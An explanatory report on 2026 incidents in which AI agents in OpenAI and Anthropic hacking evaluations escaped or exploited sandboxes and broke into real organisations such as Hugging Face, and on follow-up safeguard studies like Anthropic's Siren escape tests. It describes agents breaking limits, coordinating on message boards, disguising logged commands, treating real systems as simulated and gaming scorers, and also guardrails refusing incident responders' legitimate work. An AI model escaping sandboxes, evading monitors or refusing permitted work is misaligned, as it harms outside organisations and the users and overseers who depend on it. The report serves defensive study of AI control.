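On 8 July, agents reached the public internet through a flaw OpenAI had not known about in the rebuilt service. They also set up a new message board. When one agent tried to connect directly to the internet the next day, OpenAI's egress control blocked the connection, but the agent got around it through the shared service, a route the control did not guard.

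Several agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tests. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke in by exploiting flaws in Hugging Face's systems and using credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers, took passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

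OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research examine the agents' records over six days. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, all meant to work in isolation from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

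The two investigations differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents had already worked out how to produce the secret text that proved success, but in their reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

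Both accounts trace the behaviour to tasks that could not be done honestly. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

### Two companies investigate the same attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company could not identify the model behind the system. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets that other developers download from it.

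OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its own network, where agents in a further test run were gaining control of more machines. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they told Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

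Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading models through commercial services, which meant sending them large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because, according to Hugging Face, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

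This problem is easy to miss in overall refusal rates because refusals are not spread evenly. A classifier that refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic may refuse almost every request from someone analysing an attack during an emergency, because they send little except the kind of text the classifier is designed to stop.

Hugging Face did not name the providers, and it says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves before they need it. A local model keeps stolen passwords from leaving the company. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also tells security teams to plan for the possibility that guardrails will block their investigations. Willison suspects that such restrictions may be making people less safe overall. When he asked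 Claude Fable 5 to proofread his article about the incident, it refused and switched him to a weaker model.

Providers can reduce the problem by approving defenders in advance, as Anthropic did when it gave selected organisations Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. But a company that first looks for help during an attack may not have time to apply.

### What OpenAI's later tests can show

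After the incident, OpenAI tested whether the missing safeguards would have made a difference. It built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises systems outside its assigned ExploitGym task. The production system prompt and the software that normally surrounds the model could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold, compared with the simpler prompts OpenAI uses for research models. OpenAI also ran Auto-review on records from the incident, and Auto-review flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The production classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on the high-risk tasks as unsafe.

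The classifier result is the least surprising. ExploitGym's tasks require attacks, so a classifier would flag an agent that stayed inside its sandbox as well as one that broke out. The result suggests that a customer would struggle to run such an operation through OpenAI's products, but it doesn't show that the classifiers can tell authorised hacking from unauthorised hacking.

The 100-fold reduction is better evidence of the agents' tendencies, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and changed the prompt and the software together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. OpenAI's report attributes the reduction to ChatGPT's set-up in one passage and to Codex's in another. OpenAI was also running so many agents that even a much lower rate could leave several misbehaving. If 20,000 agents each had a 3% chance of compromising something outside their task, cutting that chance to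 0.03% would still leave about six that did so, and a single agent started the main message board that 1,200 eventually used. Fewer misbehaving agents would probably have made less progress together, but the sandbox would still have had to stop them.

Running Auto-review on old records shows whether it would have recognised the actions, but not what the agents would have done next. A blocked agent might give up or try another way. OpenAI does not report how many runs it tested or how many harmless actions Auto-review flagged. Auto-review also checks only actions that need extra permissions, while agents could post to the main message board with the ordinary permissions for installing packages, so it might never have reviewed some of the early coordination.

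Some agents also learned to make the recorded command differ from the one that ran. Wijk and colleagues found this in parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. An action check that reads only the proposed command could still miss a step disguised in this way.

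Based on these tests, the production safeguards would probably have reduced the damage, perhaps greatly. But the tests can't show that the safeguards would have prevented the intrusion, because nobody has run the same agents under the same pressure with all the layers in place.

### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI repaired the sandbox first. It removed the shared service from the research environment and now requires risky code to run in virtual machines. Two independent sets of network controls restrict those machines, so a single flaw should no longer open a route out. Any supporting service the agents can still reach must be isolated, restricted or replaced.

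OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had mainly covered coding by its own staff, to training and evaluations of its most capable models. OpenAI says the new monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though that too is a judgement in hindsight. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On 27 June the run continued by default, a failure that the pause rule addresses and that better detection alone would not have fixed.

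By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. It is also changing how it trains later models, because it found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for exploiting its surroundings. An experiment by Anthropic supports a link between such rewards and the intrusion. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. That version attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models tested did so.

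### Anthropic's incidents: an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three cases of Claude models breaking into real organisations' systems. All three happened in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models had their usual safety training, but the product classifiers and monitoring were off, as in OpenAI's tests.

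In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 looked for a fictional company, found a real one with the same name and attacked it, gaining access to several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

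No Claude model had to break out of a sandbox, because the sandbox was already open. Anthropic at first pointed to this difference and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. In September, Anthropic partly withdrew that explanation because it had relied too heavily on Claude's written statements that the systems were simulated. Closer analysis showed that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to take harmful actions to finish the task. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

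The September report also added a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but another configuration mistake prevented it from doing so. It tried to end the task seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into an outside organisation's system. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident as serious.

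### More than one layer

In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. If someone made a mistake there, nothing else would reliably stop an agent. OpenAI's sandbox had several controls, yet its agents reached the same result through a previously unknown flaw. A company therefore has to plan for both configuration mistakes and flaws that even careful staff could not have found.

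Anthropic paused its internal hacking tests and built a classifier to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It is narrower than a product classifier, which would flag the hacking exercise itself. Anthropic also moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation. It reviewed recent internal tests and found that models had exploited several sandbox configuration mistakes, though none had compromised an outside system.

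Outside organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to a set of rules when they run hacking tests:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape under close human supervision, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
- The tester confirms that each task has a solution, since agents with impossible tasks look for other ways to finish.
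- Every prompt states which targets and actions are allowed.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the exercise if the model goes outside those limits.

A sealed sandbox is not an option for tests that need internet access. In an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 an internet connection, and the model took unauthorised actions on live systems. When a test of an unreleased model needs a connection, Anthropic now works with the testers to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits.

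### Instructions instead of claims

Anthropic also changed how its prompts describe limits. It recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access". The second sentence is a claim about the environment and may be wrong. If the model then reaches a website, it could infer from that claim that the website is simulated, and nothing in the prompt forbids attacking it. The recommended instruction still applies if the sandbox is faulty and the model finds an open connection.

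An experiment with the Opus 4.7 incident shows why this could matter. Researchers replayed the run from points during the attack, added different pieces of information, and measured how often the model continued to act against the real company.

| Information added | Only read data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
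| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 50% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| A note in the user's message prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because Opus 4.7 had already acknowledged this in its reasoning. The model treated the company as part of the exercise and rarely questioned whether it had permission to attack. Telling it that it did not have permission addressed that mistake. The percentages are consistent with about 48 replays of each version, so the zero in the last row is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

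Some models break limits even when they are clearly stated. Anthropic also built simulated hacking tasks that could be solved only by breaking the stated limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever the newer models did something severely harmful, they had correctly concluded in their reasoning that the environment was fake. But in related tests, some models argued their way around explicit prohibitions, for instance by reasoning that publishing a package on a registry did not count as attacking it.

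Anthropic tested its other safeguards in more detailed replays than OpenAI's, with mixed results. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three July incidents near the start, mainly because the prompts openly described a hacking exercise. Auto mode, the action check from Claude Code, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. In a limited number of trials, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again.

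A monitor that reads completed transcripts flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The figure rose to about 50% when the researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left only user messages, tool calls and tool results. The reasoning had repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and the monitor had treated this as true. Auto mode is less exposed to this problem because its classifier never receives Claude's explanations. But the same monitor caught the internal research model mainly because that model's reasoning described the harm it was causing, so hiding the reasoning would have made this incident harder to catch.

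### The limits of a written list

On 9 October, Anthropic published more cases from its tests and its own use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a web-reading tool. Some involved US government websites. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and found minimal impact outside the company.

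In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. After coming across a page about an unsolved murder, it sent the police a made-up tip through an online form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as explaining that the prompt barred Claude from buying anything, opening accounts, logging in, giving out personal details or sending anything that could do damage, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions." The Philadelphia police say the tip went to spam and nobody investigated it, but they called the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

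These limits were the kind of instructions Anthropic now recommends, but they left a gap because whoever wrote them had not thought of a tip form. A longer list would close this gap but leave others. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

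## The Siren experiment: prompts, action checks and sandboxes together

OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face intrusion could not separate the effect of the system prompt from that of the surrounding software. On 24 November 2026, Anthropic published a test that measures several safeguards separately and then together. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic gives Claude models routine work in sandboxes with deliberate flaws and records what the models do.

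### Bait outside the sandbox

Anthropic built 26 flawed sandboxes. They include containers with and without gVisor, virtual machines, and sandboxes made with Linux's own isolation features, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a report by 杨 (2026) for the Chinese news site DoNews. The model's tasks are ordinary software development and maintenance. Outside each sandbox, the researchers leave a file, a credential or a simulated internet service that would help the model finish. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic Siren* notes that the model cannot complete some tasks without leaving the sandbox.

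The scenarios also contain "tempters", such as a deadline, a warning about the consequences of failure or an instruction to search thoroughly. None of them includes an instruction to leave the sandbox or permission to use anything outside it. The flawed sandboxes run inside a hardened outer one to stop an escaped model from reaching real systems.

Combining these elements produced more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) lists the six models tested on them: Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. All six ran without the safeguards that Anthropic's products normally include.

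Anthropic measures three things:

- Reaching outside means that the model accesses, or tries to access, something beyond the sandbox.
- Use means that the model makes use of what it finds there.
- Misaligned use means that it does so in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows.

Suppose an agent has to find out why a nightly backup failed. Opening a folder outside its sandbox would count as reaching outside, and copying a log from that folder into its report would count as use. If it found an administrator's password in the folder and logged in with it to force the backup to run, that would probably count as misaligned use.

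### Results by model

Mythos 5.2 and the three 5.5 models reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was only 0.6–1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. Over 1,700 scenarios, that is about 440 cases for Mythos 5 and between 10 and 27 for each of the four newer models. When the newer models reached outside, they went on to misaligned use less than a tenth of the time.

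Faisal reports a separate escape evaluation with more than 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of them. The rate was 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic isn't sure why the newer models do better, but its researchers think supervised training data and reinforcement learning tasks that teach models to respect limits may have helped.

Reaching outside can create a risk even if the model does nothing more. Once an agent has read a password, the password is in its prompt, and an attacker could try to extract it with an instruction injected into a later document.

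The wording of the task made more difference than the pressure. Removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed the rate of reaching outside by at most 6 percentage points. Some scenarios granted wide powers over the machine, or asked for a thorough search and a list of everything the model had looked at. Removing that text lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models, a large drop given that the newer models' overall rates were 21–32%.

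Deployers reasonably write sentences like these to get thorough work, but the finding suggests they should specify where the search has to stop. The finding also makes some of the excursions easier to excuse, since a model with broad authority over a machine has some reason to think it is allowed to look around.

### Three safeguards, separately and together

The simplest safeguard was a longer system prompt that named the type of sandbox and gave six rules about its limits, including "stop and say so when the task needs something you were not given". With this prompt, models reached outside those limits 68–96% less often. For Mythos 5.2 and the 5.5 series, the rate fell by roughly 90% or more, to about 2% or lower. The smallest reduction, 68%, must therefore have been for Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1, the models with the most misaligned use.

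Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox, which lowered the rate at which they reached outside it by 7 to 33 percentage points. Without the tool, a stuck model can exploit the flaw or abandon the task. With it, the model can also tell the deployer about the flaw. This seems most valuable for tasks that a model can't finish honestly, like the unsolved ones that dominated the agents' messages before the Hugging Face intrusion.

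The remaining safeguard was auto mode, Claude Code's action check. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that in replays of recorded runs, auto mode blocked the first command that read or fetched the forbidden material in 96–100% of the cases of misaligned use. Like OpenAI's replays of Auto-review, these replays don't show what the model would have tried after the block.

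| Safeguard | Effect in Siren |
|---|---|
| System prompt with the sandbox's rules | Reaching outside falls by 68–96% |
| Tool for reporting flaws | Reaching outside falls by 7–33 percentage points |
| Auto mode | Blocks 96–100% of misaligned use in replays |
| All three | Models reach outside in 0–3.7% of scenarios |

With all three in place, misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1%, or about two scenarios, in Mythos 5.

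These ranges aren't enough to tell how much each safeguard added to the others. If auto mode missed 4% of Mythos 5's misaligned use, it would cut the rate from 25.8% to about 1% on its own, and the prompt and the reporting tool would have to prevent most of the rest. If auto mode missed almost none, the prompt and the reporting tool would have added little, but they would still be worth having because a model that never tries to leave doesn't depend on auto mode to stop it.

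The zeros are encouraging but leave some room for doubt. Zero cases in 1,700 unrelated trials would make a true rate above about 0.2% unlikely. Siren's scenarios are variations on 26 sandboxes, so they provide less evidence than unrelated trials would.

### Temptation and suspicion

Siren's rates are probably higher than those in ordinary work, because Anthropic put a flaw and a reward for exploiting it in every scenario, and most real tasks have neither. 杨 reports Anthropic's caution that the results are not estimates of real-world risk, and that the safeguards cannot replace configuring a sandbox correctly and repairing its flaws. The comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute rates, since every model faced the same scenarios.

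That comparison could still mislead if newer models are better at recognising a test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that an agent that knows it is being evaluated may change its behaviour and undermine the results. A model might become suspicious if, while trying to finish a task, it found a credential just outside a flawed sandbox.

Tests other than Siren also suggest that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for saying little or nothing about which way this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's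 behaviour, or by how much.

A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released together with Mythos 5.2, suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed the model in an environment where it could cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely changed the rate for Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. These findings are tentative, as they come from a few days' work on one environment.

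If suspicion had as strong an effect in Siren, it would explain much of the newer models' improvement but probably not all of it. A fivefold reduction would lower Mythos 5.1's rate from 12.7% to about 2.5%, still above the worst newer model's 1.6%. A model that suspects a test may behave better because it thinks it is being watched, but it may also behave worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In Anthropic's simulated hacking tasks, newer models that did something severely harmful had always concluded first that the environment was fake.

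### Anthropic as its own examiner

Anthropic wrote Siren's scenarios, decided what counts as a reasonable reading of a task, and published the results for its own models. Deciding whether a use is misaligned requires judgement, especially where the prompt grants broad authority. A stricter examiner might count more of the newer models' excursions as misaligned. Their excursion rate was 21–32%, but the rate counted as misaligned was 0.6–1.6%, so many cases are open to dispute.

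Anthropic also used Siren both to tune auto mode and to test it, and a check often does better on the kind of case its developers tuned it for. When Apollo Research attacked auto mode in simulated coding sessions, the improved version still missed 7% of dangerous actions, compared with 0–4% of misaligned use in Siren. The two tests differ in other ways, but Apollo's figure is the safer one for deployers to use in planning.

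Since Haiku 5.5, Anthropic has run Siren on new models before release. The company could catch a bad model this way, but its developers also have a reason to train for the test. If they train models on very similar scenarios, a low score will be weaker evidence of how those models behave in a sandbox Anthropic didn't design.

Outside investigation would help with both problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) announces an agreement for METR to investigate the four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. METR gets transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and can talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and does not cover Siren, but similar access would let outsiders check how Anthropic classified Siren's results.

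### When miss rates multiply

The miss rates of several safeguards can be multiplied to estimate their combined miss rate only if the safeguards fail independently. For safeguards A and B, this means that B is no more likely to miss a dangerous action when A has missed it. If A misses 10% of dangerous actions and B misses 5%, together they would then miss 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

The general rule is

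P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

Out of 1,000 dangerous actions, A misses 100 and B misses 50. The result depends on how far those two groups overlap.

| Actions that both miss | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 5, as expected if failures are independent | 0.5% |
| 25 | 2.5% |
| 50 | 5% |

In the last row, A adds no protection, because B alone would also have missed 5%. If *p* and *q* are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures, the combined miss rate is *pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)). Even a moderate correlation of 0.3 raises it from the 0.5% given by simple multiplication to about 2.5%.

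In Anthropic's study of permission requests, human testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if their failures had been independent of auto mode's. Commands that look innocent to a classifier may also look innocent to a person.

Safeguards that rely on the same information are especially likely to fail together. If a user's request is ambiguous, the agent may take it as permission to delete something, and an action check that reads the same request may allow the deletion. Using similar models for the agent and the check could make this worse, because they may interpret requests in similar ways. Anthropic's probe and classifier for harmful conversations probably overlap less, because the probe reads the model's activations and the classifier reads the text.

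A mistake by the people running the system can also defeat several safeguards at once. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in tests built by the same partner, where the prompt said there was no internet access but a misconfigured sandbox provided it. The prompt made the sandbox's failure more dangerous because it gave the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated. In one case, the same false assumption also misled a monitor. Multiplying the usual miss rates of the sandbox, the prompt and the monitor would have badly underestimated the chance of all three failing together.

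Attackers deliberately create overlap in what the safeguards miss. A person who can try repeatedly will keep changing an attack until it gets past every check, so the attacks that reach the last safeguard are those the earlier ones handle worst. A miss rate measured on ordinary attacks is a poor estimate of how often a safeguard will miss these attacks.

Siren can estimate the second term in the formula above, how often the other safeguards fail once the sandbox has failed, because the sandbox is flawed in every scenario. But Anthropic planted those flaws. In a real escape, the model may first have to search hard for a flaw, and a model persistent enough to find one may also be more likely to disregard a rule in its prompt. Siren also gives the models no malicious instructions, so its results don't show how the same safeguards would perform against prompt injection.

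### Can a sandbox hold a highly capable agent?

How much all this matters depends on how often a well-built sandbox fails. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, takes up this question after the summer's incidents in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He tries to avoid working on AI and describes his role as mostly refereeing other people's arguments.

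The case for sandboxing is that its failures have often come from companies doing it badly. According to Green, an OpenAI team saw an agent posting to the message board in late May and did nothing. After the package service crashed in July, OpenAI rebuilt it without fixing a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been publicly known for weeks. Neither failure required an unusually clever agent. The security company Sophos similarly argues that familiar security controls would have stopped Anthropic's incidents. It quotes Anthropic's conclusion that test environments increasingly need the same standard of security as any other system a model runs in.

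A review of incidents by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, supports part of this argument. In most of its cases, the agent used network access it had been given rather than escaping from a sandbox. Someone had granted that access either because the task required it or by mistake. Closing accidental connections and installing security updates promptly would presumably prevent many such incidents.

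One reason not to rely on a sandbox is that it can have flaws nobody knows about. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through a chain of previously unknown flaws in the package service, for which no update existed yet. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that capable models could also find and exploit known kinds of container weakness on the benchmark introduced in UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*

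The chance of an escape also grows with the number of attempts. Anthropic points out that hacking tests favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that companies run them many thousands of times. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the probability that at least one of 20,000 agents would succeed would be 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%.

This sum also assumes independence, which is doubtful when every agent faces the same sandbox. If the sandbox has no flaw that these agents can find, all 20,000 will fail. If one agent finds a flaw and tells the others, as agents did on OpenAI's message boards, thousands can use it. The overall risk therefore depends mostly on whether the sandbox has a flaw the agents can find. Preventing agents from communicating limits the damage if one of them finds a flaw, and a second barrier of a different kind, such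 as OpenAI's two independent sets of network controls, makes a breach less likely.

In a further incident in September, Green writes, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest internal model after an agent used DNS to reach an outside chatbot. DNS is the system that translates website names into network addresses. Defenders of sandboxing can argue that stricter limits on outgoing traffic would have closed this route. Sceptics can answer that OpenAI left it open even after spending the summer repairing its sandboxes.

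Better engineering seems to be the right first remedy, since so many of the known incidents involved mistakes that ordinary security practice covers. The incidents are much weaker evidence that a well-built sandbox would be enough, because few of them tested a sandbox without such mistakes, and agents are becoming more capable.

The argument for sandboxing is also stronger for an agent that can work in isolation than for one that has to deal with the outside world. In one of the Coalition for Secure AI's cases, a consumer agent built on Claude was using a gym's booking system that did not check who was allowed to cancel a reservation. The agent cancelled a stranger's reservation without anyone asking it to. An egress control could have prevented this only by blocking the gym's system altogether, which would have made the agent useless. The proper remedy was a permission check in the gym's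 software.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) measured this limitation in agents based on three companies' models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents ran in a sandbox where a gate outside the model controlled which files they could delete. In 1,950 repeated trials, about half of them legitimate requests, no agent deleted a file outside the scope of its permission. Within that scope, however, attackers got agents to delete files in 36 of 42 cases when the models had the most room to respond. Newer models might resist more of these attacks, but the gate would not help them because it could not tell a deletion the user wanted from one an attacker had requested.
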